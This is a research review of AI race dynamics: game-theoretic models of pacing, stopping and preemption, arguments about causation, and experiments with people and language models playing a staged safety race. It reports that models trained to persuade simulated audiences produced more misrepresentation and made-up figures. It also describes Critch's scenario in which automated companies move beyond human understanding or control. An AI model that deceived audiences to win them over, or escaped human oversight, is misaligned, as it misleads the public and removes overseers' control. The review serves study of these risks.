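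A developer that breaks this arrangement can race unseen for L units of time and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts. Pacing survives only up to a maximum lag, L*, at which secret racing is worth as much as pacing. With the example's numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.4. Secret racing is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and approaches 0.417 if the rival never notices, and L* is about 0.61. If the hazard is 0.6, secret racing is less dangerous and L* falls to about 0.09. Secrecy therefore does the most harm to restraint when the danger is moderate, because pacing can survive any lag if the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff and cannot survive even a very short lag if it is below the lower cutoff.

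Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by giving outside evaluators a permanent place in the company. In the 2013 model, knowing a rival's capabilities often made the race more dangerous, because a developer could use that knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up. When developers can respond to each other, they can also use it to punish cheating, which helps deter it.

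The arrangement is brittle, though, because a single false report of cheating would start a race that never ends. The model excludes this possibility by assuming that information arrives late but is never wrong. It also treats a hidden system as harmless until its release, which is doubtful when companies already use unreleased models internally. Shortening the lag wouldn't rule out a race either. In the version with hidden models, it is an equilibrium for evenly matched developers to race at every lag and every hazard, since a developer that slows down alone has no immediate effect on the danger and its rival doesn't find out until later.

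### Stopping for good

Two months earlier, in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) had modeled a race in which a developer that stops can never start again. Both developers advance at the same speed until they stop. Danger comes only from raising the highest capability reached so far, so it ends once both have stopped, and they keep earning profits from what they have built. The model includes no safety work that catches up, so stopping is the only way to end the danger.

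If two developers can each see immediately when the other stops, the race has a ceiling. This is the capability at which a developer would want to stop if an equally capable rival had just stopped, because the proportional gain in profit from continuing would no longer exceed the hazard. When both developers reach this point, each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too. Each can therefore end the race by stopping, so neither goes further. They don't need an agreement, but each must be able to observe the other and be confident that the other is rational.

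The capability at which rivals stop can still be high. In one example, two developers divide a market according to their capabilities. A developer whose rival never advanced would stop at a capability of about 1.9, but two evenly matched rivals can continue to about 3.5, where the hazard is nearly twice as high.

The argument is weaker when developers are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A developer that stops first loses profits as its rival advances, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. If the news is slow enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain eventually. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a race would end in disaster after one unit of time on average, but racing forever is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. If news arrives faster than that, developers eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each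 would still prefer the other to stop first, so they may overshoot the ceiling, but only slightly if detection is fast.

Doubt about the rival does more damage than delay. Suppose that a rival may be of a type that never stops, perhaps because it doesn't believe in the danger. In the same example with an average delay of two units, the results depend on how probable each developer thinks it is that the other is rational:

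- Below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational developers may all stop at once or all race forever, depending on what they expect of each other.
- Above 17%, stopping first becomes worth the gamble. If the probability is one half, two rational developers race forever at most 4% of the time.

The thresholds are this low because, in the example, stopping together is worth about eight times as much as racing forever. If the developers had less to gain from a joint stop, they would need more trust.

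Faster detection can make restraint harder before it makes it easier. A developer that expects a joint stop is tempted to continue until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and it loses less by waiting if that proof arrives sooner. With an 8% chance that the rival is rational, cutting the average detection delay below about 2.3 units eliminates the joint stop. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below about 0.56, so the developers race at any delay between the two.

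These results depend on the danger ending when developers stop. If existing systems stayed dangerous forever, a developer that stopped would avoid only the danger that further progress would have added. Fudenberg and Koh show that a high but flat hazard would then not end the race, and that raising the hazard by the same amount everywhere would prolong it, because developers would have less of a future to protect. In their later model, systems above the threshold also stay dangerous during a pause, but danger can still encourage restraint because safety work eventually makes those systems safe. Whether danger encourages restraint therefore depends partly on whether safety research can make systems safe after developers have built them.

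### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* replaces the choice of speed with a single choice of when to deploy AGI. The first of two developers to deploy pays a cost I and ends the race. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the other developer gets a share S, assumed to be close to zero. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each of them D. The two payoffs are:

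going first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

coming second = SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a developer compares them. The paper calls this the cancellation effect. Going first is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that does not include D.

If V = 20, I = 10, D = 100, S = 0 and the system has an 80% chance of being safe, going first is worth 16 − 20 − 10 = −14. Coming second is worth −20, because the other developer's system carries the same risk and the loser gets no prize. A rational developer therefore goes first even though it expects to lose by doing so. Going first beats coming second once V exceeds 12.5, but it has a positive expected value only once V exceeds 37.5. The suicide region is the range between these two values. If D were 1,000 instead of 100, the region would stretch from 12.5 to 262.5. The larger catastrophe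 would not change when developers deploy, but many deployments that had been worth their risk would no longer be.

This argument does not require a developer to believe that its rival is about to deploy. If both expect V to rise until somebody deploys, each would rather deploy slightly before the other, so the expected date keeps getting earlier until V is only 12.5, where going first is no better than going second. Economists call this preemption. The result is an extreme coordination failure, because both would get 0 if neither ever deployed, which is better than −14 or −20.

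The cancellation is exact only if the system is equally safe whoever deploys it. The paper also considers developers who each think their own system is safer than the rival's, which gives each an extra reason to go first, worth D times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If a developer thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and the rival's 75%, its threshold drops from 12.5 to 6.25, and a larger D lowers it further, so fear of catastrophe speeds up deployment. The same formula implies that a developer that thought its rival's system was safer would wait longer, and that a larger D would lengthen the wait. When D is enormous, even a small difference in perceived safety outweighs everything else, so the claim that D doesn't matter holds only in a very special case.

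### Why the models disagree

The most important difference is what a developer expects to happen if it waits. In the preemption model, the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". The model leaves out the outcome in which both hold back, so waiting means coming second. In the paper's comparison with nuclear deterrence, a state that doesn't strike first keeps the peace, so waiting is worth 0 instead of −20. With the numbers above, this raises the threshold for going first from 12.5 to 37.5, and the suicide region disappears.

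Fudenberg and Koh's models give much the same answer as the preemption model when they also assume that rivals always race. Slowing down against an equally advanced rival then doesn't lower the hazard, so the danger gives no reason to hold back and racing is best. In *Racing to Ruin*, developers race to disaster in every equilibrium if they are nearly certain that their rivals will never stop. The suicide region is therefore better evidence of what happens when developers expect no restraint from each other than of whether they must expect none.

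Restraint also depends on how far ahead a developer is. In the pacing model, the leading developer can slow down and lower the danger until its rival catches up. If the hazard is high enough, this is worth doing even if the rival never slows. In the preemption model, either developer could deploy now, so waiting gains no time. A one-year gap between developers is closer to the pacing model, while a one-week gap is closer to the preemption model.

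The models also differ in what waiting achieves. In the preemption model, safety research makes a system more likely to be safe over time, but a developer doesn't benefit from this if its rival deploys immediately, so it compares going first and coming second at the same value of π. In the pacing model, both developers can wait while safety work catches up, then resume at a safe speed.

Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "risk" for two quantities. Fudenberg and Koh vary the probability of disaster per unit of time, while the cancellation effect concerns the size of the loss. In the preemption model, a higher probability of disaster delays deployment because the winner is less likely to collect its prize. Reducing π from 80% to 50% raises the threshold from 12.5 to 20. This restrains developers only weakly, because the size of the loss still has no effect on when they deploy.

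The two approaches differ on what would follow a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident that convinces developers of the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that it would not slow the race unless it led to new rules about who pays or who profits, and that it could speed up developers who each think themselves the safest. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident could raise developers' estimate of the hazard past a cutoff, making pacing possible or ending universal racing. A real accident might not show which prediction is right, because it would probably change the law and developers' trust in each other at the same time.

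They also recommend different remedies. If the rival will go ahead regardless, only a change in payoffs can help. In the numerical example, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize would raise the threshold to 62.5, the level at which deployment is worth the risk for the two developers combined. Making the deployer alone liable for 200, twice the loss each developer would suffer, would have the same effect, but no company or state could cover that liability for a truly global catastrophe. If the rival might hold back, reliable information about its progress may be enough, as in the pacing model. The preemption paper agrees that inspection can calm a race while both sides are far from AGI, but expects it to intensify the race near the end, when a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. It therefore recommends combining inspection with a share of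 the prize for the loser.

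## Can a race be a cause, and what would go wrong without rivals?

A model can show that rivals would rush under certain incentives. Saying that rivalry caused a particular rushed release adds the claim that the release would have gone differently if the rivalry had been different. Such claims are easy to make but hard to check, partly because people who make them rarely say what they imagine in place of the rivalry.

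### What makes something a cause

The philosopher James Woodward set out the interventionist account of causation in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On this account, competition causes carelessness if changing the competition, and nothing else, would change how careful developers are. The words "and nothing else" rule out correlations that come from a shared cause. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, a barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure produces both, so forcing the needle down by hand wouldn't bring rain. Similarly, a breakthrough that makes AI look valuable may attract new developers and make existing ones hurry, so competition and haste would rise together even if neither affected the other.

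Woodward calls a suitable change an intervention. It has to override whatever normally determines the amount of competition, and it can affect safety only through competition. Suppose a government merges two developers and also requires the merged company to test each system for six months. If safety improves, the tests may be the reason, so the merger is weak evidence about the effect of competition.

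The effect of competition is then a difference between two settings in the same circumstances:

effect = safety with competition at level A − safety with competition at level B

The claim should specify the circumstances because the same change can have different effects in different places. A new rival may greatly affect developers who fear their technology but barely affect those who think it harmless and would hurry anyway.

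Something can be a cause even if nobody can intervene on it. The moon's gravity causes the tides although nobody can move the moon, because we can use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would do if the moon's pull were different. Likewise, rivalry could in principle be a cause in AI development even though nobody can rerun the last five years without the rivals. But Newton's theory is well tested, while theories of AI races contradict each other, so the reliability of an answer about AI depends on the model used to reach it.

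Many things count as causes on this account. A gardener who fails to water a plant causes its death, because watering would have saved it. By the same reasoning, the lack of a regulator can be a cause of a rushed release, alongside competition, an investor's deadline and a manager's decision. Showing that competition was a cause therefore does not show that it was the main cause, or that the manager was blameless.

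Asking whether the same thing would have happened anyway fails as a test for a cause when a second cause would have taken over from the first. Geneticists face this problem when disabling one gene changes nothing because a backup gene switches on, so they disable the backup first and then vary the gene they are studying. Suppose a developer cuts a month of testing because a rival is about to launch, but its investors would have demanded the same cut without a rival. Competition caused the decision even though it made no difference to the release date. A regulator considering whether to reduce the number of competitors needs to know the overall difference, which is zero here, while a historian of the decision needs to know which pressure was at work.

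Competition can also have opposing effects that cancel out. It might reduce safety by leading developers to release sooner, but improve it by letting customers leave a developer whose products fail. If the two effects were equally strong, more competition would not change safety overall. A study that found no overall effect would therefore not prove that rivals never lead each other to cut corners.

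Even a clean comparison doesn't show how competition has its effect. In *Micro, Macro, and Mechanisms*, Ylikoski describes the mechanistic account of explanation, which social scientists and philosophers of biology developed independently. On this account, explaining an outcome means identifying who took part, what they were able and inclined to do, how their actions combined, and what could have stopped the process. For a rushed release, that means showing how news of a rival's progress reached the managers, how it changed their beliefs or options, what they decided, and how their decision made the product more dangerous. Ylikoski and the sociologist Peter Hedström combine this account with Woodward's, so that a detail belongs in the explanation only if changing it would have changed the outcome.

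Ylikoski warns that people often confuse explaining an effect with justifying the claim that it exists. An experiment could establish that competition makes people less careful before anyone knows why. Conversely, a story in which every step is plausible may describe a process too weak to matter. Minutes of managers discussing a rival's launch date are good evidence of a mechanism, but they don't show what the managers would have done without the rival.

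### Managers who respond and firms that disappear

Competition can reduce safety through the choices developers make. A manager learns that a rival will launch in May, expects to lose customers by launching in July, and drops the tests planned for June. In all the race models described so far, developers likewise compare payoffs and pick the best reply.

It can also work through selection, in which cautious developers lose money, staff or market share and drop out. The economist Armen Alchian illustrated selection in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) by imagining thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight that none of them had. Surviving firms can likewise behave as if they had calculated the most profitable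 policy, when in fact the market has removed the others.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen to safety. Suppose careful developers have half of an industry's business and grow 10% a year, while hasty ones have the other half and grow 20%. The hasty developers' share rises to 70% after ten years and 85% after twenty, even though no developer has changed its practices and no manager has worried about a rival.

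Selection requires lasting differences between developers, a real disadvantage to being careful, and time. AI is not an ideal case because a few developers do most of the leading work, and a rich parent company can support a slow one for years, so bankruptcy is probably a weak force. Selection may work faster on the people and money inside the industry. Investors choose which start-ups to fund, boards replace managers who fall behind, and engineers move to whichever company has the best models.

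If developers choose to hurry in response to rivals, a developer that learns its rival has slowed down should have less reason to hurry. If the market instead selects developers that are hasty for other reasons, the same news would not slow them down, and the survivors may stay hasty long after the competition has ended. Interviews would be misleading in both cases. A manager who responds to rivals has a motive to deny it, or to exaggerate it as an excuse, while a manager whom the market selected for haste can honestly say that rivals never entered the discussion.

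### When it doesn't matter who does it

Some social scientists think that people's situation can explain an outcome better than their character or aims can. Kenneth Waltz made this argument about states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States with very different governments and aims have repeatedly balanced against whichever state was becoming too strong, and Waltz thought that a pattern shared by such different states can't come from their individual characters. He attributed it to the structure of the international system, in which no authority stands above the states and some are stronger than others. He thought this structure acts indirectly, through competition, which punishes states that ignore it, and through socialization, which makes states resemble one another.

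Debra Satz and John Ferejohn's *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994) gives a reason to expect structural explanations to work in some places and fail in others. They argue that economists' theory of the firm works better than their theory of the consumer because a firm that ignores profit in a competitive market goes out of business, whereas a consumer who shops foolishly remains in the market. The tighter the constraints, the less the actors' individual traits matter. Applied to AI, the argument implies that structural explanations fit some developers better than others. A start-up with six months of cash has little room to act on its founders' convictions, while a division of a very profitable company has much more freedom to act on its leaders' convictions.

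The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit explain how a structure can be relevant to an effect without directly producing it. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, a particular molecule breaks the glass, but if that molecule had missed, another would almost certainly have broken it because the water was boiling. They call an explanation that cites the boiling a program explanation, by analogy with a computer program that ensures a result while the electronics produce it. In the same way, fierce competition might make it nearly certain that some developer will release an unsafe system early, even though a particular executive approves the release. Competition would then explain why some company rushed, but not why it was this one.

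People can also easily mistake the effect of having more developers for the effect of rivalry. If each developer has a 10% chance of releasing something dangerous for reasons of its own, the chance that at least one will do so is 41% with five developers and 65% with ten. The risk rises even though none of them pays attention to the others.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch applies structural thinking to AI by describing processes that reach the same result whichever agents fill the roles. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look at something, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Persuading everyone to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

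Critch's main example is a story about companies that adopt software to automate management. Those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, humans lose the ability to understand or stop them, and eventually the companies use up resources that people need to live. Critch then retells the story with the same ending, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed. One could blame the combined behaviour of many agents or the pressure to produce. Critch regards these as compatible explanations, like chemical and biological descriptions of the same body, but the first suggests making each agent care more about human survival, while the second suggests reducing the pressure.

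Critch counts AI companies' race to the bottom on safety as a process of this kind, because a company that keeps its standards falls behind. He thinks a process this robust must contain a control loop, which corrects departures from the usual course. Here the loop is competition, which replaces slow producers with fast ones. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, argues in a comment (as tkgilbert) for examining features of the whole market, such as whether it has monopolies, unions or regulators captured by the industry. This makes the claim easier to test, because markets differ in all these ways.

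The stories are weak evidence that the process is robust. Critch changes who does what but keeps the competitive pressure in every version, so the stories can't show what would happen without it. They also depend on the automated companies pursuing goals that have drifted away from what people want. If the companies still served their owners' long-term interests, the same pressure to produce might end less badly. Critch accepts that a single powerful agency could also cover the Earth in factories, but he claims this is more likely with several, because competition favours whichever produces fastest.

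Gan's model of three racing developers gives a rough measure of how much one developer's decision matters. If one almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their chips to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction from imposing the same limit on all three, and the restrained developer would gain by speeding up again. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objects to treating coordination failure as a cause. Competition is a narrower idea, though, and one can at least say what changing it would involve.

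### A developer with no rivals

The main objection to blaming competition is that a developer without rivals might also take too much risk. It may ignore harm to others, care too little about the future, or think the technology is safer than it is. Gan's model helps to estimate how much these factors matter because it separates a developer's reasons for moving fast.

Each developer in the model chooses what share of its chips to use for capability research. A larger share brings the finish closer but leaves safety research less time before each dangerous step. Gan calls the danger that one more month of delay would remove "the value of a month", V. At V = 1%, another month lowers the total hazard by 0.01. In the main calculation V is higher for faster developers, and each developer speeds up until V reaches a hurdle:

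hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25% and π = 1/2. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning the prize. Fitting κ so that racing developers put half their chips into research gives κ = 0.075. At that value, a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

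The hurdle is then 8.25% a month. Discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points. Another 0.5 comes from the hazard externality, which arises because each developer counts only its own stake, though a catastrophe would destroy all three. The contest for the prize contributes the remaining 7.5. The table shows what happens without the externality, the contest, or both.

| Forces at work besides discounting | Hurdle (% a month) | Chips used for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
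|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.25 | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

The common rule assumes that safety research gets 5% of the chips. With 25%, the last figure would be 4%.

How much of the danger is attributed to the prize depends on whether the contest or the developer's undercounting of damage is removed first, because each multiplies the other's effect. A developer that counts only a third of the damage acts as if every reason for speed, including the prize, were three times as strong. Removing the contest first therefore closes 91% of the gap between the top and bottom rows, while removing it second closes only 39%. If full speed carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, the figures are 69% and 20%.

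But both forces depend on rivals. With N = 1, the formula reduces to r, so a lone developer would choose the same pace as the common rule and take 69 months instead of 18. In Gan's model, rivals therefore account for the entire gap, however one divides it between the prize and the externality.

But this lone developer is patient and knows exactly how dangerous its technology is. The formula also shows how impatient or misinformed it would have to be to go as fast as three rivals. If it were only impatient, it would need an extreme discount rate of 8.25% a month, at which a profit one year away is worth 37% of the same profit today. At a more ordinary 20% a year, it would accept a probability of catastrophe between 12% and 33%, which is worse than the common rule but far below 75%.

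Misjudging the danger is a more serious possibility. V is proportional to the hazard, so a lone developer that believed full speed carried a 4% chance of catastrophe, when the real chance was 75%, would go as fast as the three racers. Three developers who believed the chance was about 12% would go that fast with no prize to compete for. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe are between 5% and 10%. Those estimates are not for development at full speed, which should be more dangerous, but they make an error of this size easy to imagine. Overconfidence could therefore account for some of the 7.5 points attributed to the contest.

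The objection is stronger if the danger is smaller. When full speed carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, the value of a month at the racing pace is only 1.7%. A lone developer that discounted the future at about 20% a year would then match the three racers' pace without misjudging anything.

Gan's common rule serves the developers' joint interest and ignores everyone else's losses, so a lone developer that followed it could still move much too fast for the public's good. This omission matters most for harms that the developer would survive. Even a selfish monopolist has a reason to avoid a catastrophe that would end its business, but it has much less reason to prevent criminals from using its product to defraud strangers, unless a court makes it pay. Removing rivals might do very little to reduce such harms.

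Rivals affect the pace of development only if a developer without them would have a use for the extra time. If developers learned nothing from safety research, V would be negative at every speed in Gan's model, and even a lone developer would hurry, because waiting would only prolong the exposure to danger. The result therefore depends as much on the assumption that research makes later systems safer as on any assumption about competition.

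Gan's other checks change the size of the effects more than their direction. If the period of rapid progress lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes developers settle at half their chips, because hurrying through a short, dangerous period avoids more exposure. If κ stays at 0.075, they race at the maximum of 95%, and removing the contest still closes 91% or 92% of the gap for every length tested between 9 and 36 months. When Gan varies one assumption at a time and refits the rest, removing the contest first closes between 69% and 96% of the gap.

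All of these checks leave out the money that developers earn from customers along the way. That is probably why developers in the model with no prize to win put only a third of 1% of their chips into research, which is hard to believe of any real company. Even a monopolist can earn more by improving its systems, so the model probably overstates how much slower development would be without rivals.

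### Which change, compared with what

"Less competition" could mean fewer developers, a smaller prize, or a prize that depends less on arriving early. In Gan's model, these interventions have very different effects.

| Change from three racing developers | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A fourth developer joins | 14.6 | 81% |
| No change | 18 | 75% |
| One developer almost stops, the others respond | about 20 for the others | 57% |
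| Two developers instead of three | 27.7 | 53% |
| A head start counts for half as much | 29.4 | 49% |
| A head start counts for nothing | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 69 | 6% |

"Race dynamics make AI dangerous" could refer to any of these comparisons, so someone thinking of the last row will disagree with someone thinking of the fourth, even if they accept the same model. A claim specific enough to be right or wrong would be that, among three developers who know the danger, halving the advantage of a head start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. This claim includes the change, the starting point and the outcome.

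We need to specify the outcome as carefully as the change. The table assumes that a fourth developer leaves the industry's total danger the same at any given pace. Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each developer adds its own danger. The hurdle then falls from 8.25% to about 8.0% when the fourth arrives, because each developer has a smaller chance of the prize. All of them slow down a little, but the probability of catastrophe still rises because there is one more place where it could start.

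## Does competition lower safety in experiments and in other fields?

Gan's percentages describe developers who reason as the model assumes. Experiments and studies of other fields can show how people actually behave under competition. The most useful evidence compares people who face strong rivals with similar people who face weak ones or none. The experiments that stage a technology race don't make that comparison. Studies of scientists, car inspections and hospitals do, and not all of them find that competition makes things worse.

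### People in a two-company race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 340 people recruited online finished the experiment. Each person ran a company racing another participant's company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice and who was ahead. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

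The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. In each round, the companies also got 1 point each if both were Safe and 2 points each if both were Unsafe. If only one was Unsafe, it got 2.4 points and the other got 0.6.

At the end, a company that had won or tied could lose everything it had earned. The probability of this loss was the share of its choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance of losing everything. A company that came second got no prize but faced no such risk.

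The table shows the average total for companies that make the same choice in every round. Where the two companies choose differently, the Unsafe company's total is listed first. The last column shows how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | One always Unsafe, the other always Safe | Both always Unsafe | People's Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
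| 10% | 59, 59 | 109.4, 5.4 | 61.2, 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59, 59 | 48.6, 5.4 | 27.2, 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59, 59 | 12.2, 5.4 | 6.8, 6.8 | 56% |

When the maximum risk is 10%, Unsafe is the better policy whether the rival is Safe or Unsafe. Both companies also do slightly better when both are Unsafe than when both are Safe, so mutual racing is not a coordination failure. At 60% and 90%, the totals form a stag hunt. At 60%, a company choosing between these two policies should be Safe only if it thinks its rival is at least 68% likely to be Safe, while at 90%, a 3% chance is enough.

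People chose Unsafe about equally often at both risk levels, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting the data that the higher risk would make them more careful. People's appetite for risk, measured with a gambling task, didn't predict their choices either. The risk level may have mattered so little because people weren't limited to the two policies in the table. A company that chooses Unsafe just once against an always-Safe rival wins by half a step, and in a nine-round race at the 90% level it runs only a 10% risk of losing everything.

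People chose Unsafe more often at the 10% risk level, but this group is hard to compare with the others because Fernández Domingos and Han added it later and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% at the 60% level. When the researchers adjusted for nationality and other traits, the risk level made no significant difference.

### The rival's last move, and falling behind

The rival's most recent choice affected people's decisions more than the size of the risk did. The odds that a person would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

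Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan this analysis in advance, and the size of the effect depends on the method. For people who had just chosen Safe themselves, the odds rose by a factor of about 1.8 in the main analysis. They rose by a factor of only 1.3 in an analysis that allowed for each pair's general tendency towards Unsafe play, which falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Some of the apparent reaction may therefore come from pairs in which both people would have played Unsafe anyway.

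The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both people had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This is barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant if the analysis leaves out each person's first move. Among people who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, and those who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. That may be because Unsafe work is faster, so people inclined to choose it tend to be ahead.

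Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which people copy whichever strategies earn the most. Two of the four strategies are to always play Safe and to always play Unsafe. The other two start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. If people copy success reliably, the model predicts almost entirely Unsafe play at the two lower risk levels and almost none at 90%, which is very different from the real choices. It comes close to those choices only when people barely respond to success and often switch at random, so the match does little to explain why people chose as they did.

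Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so the results can show how people respond to a rival's choices, but not whether they would have been more careful alone. A group working towards the same prize without an opponent would have tested this.

The experiment also leaves out shared disaster. A company's risks can ruin only that company, and losing the race even protects it. At the 90% level, a company that stays half a step behind an always-Unsafe rival earns 16.6 points on average, while one that keeps level earns 6.8. The experiment therefore can't show how people would behave if the winner's failure ruined everyone, as in the 2013 model.

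### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven large language models play the two-company game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite chose it 83% of the time. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

The models also differed in what influenced their choices. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so it responded to the danger far more than people did. The rival's last move best predicted Claude Sonnet 5's next choice, as it did for people, while GPT-5-nano's next choice was best predicted by who was ahead.

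These results are weak evidence about companies, partly because small changes in the instructions have large effects. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, measured appetite for risk was almost unrelated to Unsafe choices.

It is also unclear how well language models follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. In another test, they replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and presented the same game to the model with different stories. The stories changed its choices when P meant Safe, but not when Q did.

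Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of players increased. But the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of more competition.

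Unlike a real company and its managers, a language model playing for points has no money, staff or reputation to lose and no one to answer to. The results would apply more directly to companies that let language models make such decisions.

### Models trained to win an audience

Competition could also affect AI systems through their training, if companies train them to do whatever wins customers. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The title refers to Moloch, the name Scott Alexander gave to coordination failure in a 2014 essay.

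The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign speeches for candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions. An audience of 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, each picked the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience chose. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the facts.

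Training made the models more persuasive and, in most cases, less honest. The table shows the cases El and Zou emphasise in their summary. Each percentage is the share of messages in which GPT-4o, another language model, found the problem.

| Model and task | Problem | Before training | After training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
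| Qwen, elections | Made-up figures | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22% |
| Qwen, elections | Populist language | 26.69% | 30.01% | +12.5% |
| Qwen, social media | Made-up figures | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| Qwen, social media | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16% |

The relative changes make some of these effects look larger than they are. The 14% rise in misrepresentation is about three more pitches in every thousand. GPT-4o checked the same pitches from the untrained model three times and found problems in 1.76% to 2.54% of them, so the rise is smaller than the variation between checks. The increase in made-up figures on social media is much clearer, at about 31 more posts in every thousand. But on the same task, Llama made up fewer figures after training, and its rate fell from 7.78% to as low as 5.53%.

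The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populist language still rose, by averages of 18% and 19%. Made-up figures in campaign speeches did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

A test with real people supports part of the finding. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions and preferred the one from the trained Llama model in 520 of 925 choices (56%), so training on a simulated audience did make the model better at persuading humans. But the test gave participants no way to check the claims, and El and Zou note that real customers might punish a seller that invents facts.

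The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because El and Zou compare the models only before and after training and have no training condition without competition. During training, the two competing messages even come from the same model, which learns from the more successful of its own drafts. A company with no rivals could use the same method to sell more headphones. The experiment does show that rewarding a model for pleasing an audience that can't check the facts can make the model less truthful. Competition may give companies a stronger reason to train models this way, but El and Zou didn't test this.

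### Scientists who race to publish

Science offers better evidence about competition itself, because some scientists have much less reason to race than others. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team that keeps working on a structure can improve it, but risks another team publishing first. Developers in the AI race models face a similar choice, but between speed and safety rather than speed and quality.

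In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that teams beaten to publication are less likely to get into a top journal and receive 21% fewer citations. They still receive most of the citations, so they lose much less by coming second than they would in a race with a single prize.

Hill and Stein could measure quality objectively because an international archive, the Protein Data Bank, scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. To estimate how important each structure had looked beforehand, they predicted its citations from facts such as the number of earlier papers on the protein. Compared with structures at the 10th percentile of predicted citations, those at the 90th were 60% more likely to be part of a race, and teams finished them more than two months faster. Their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower,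 a large difference.

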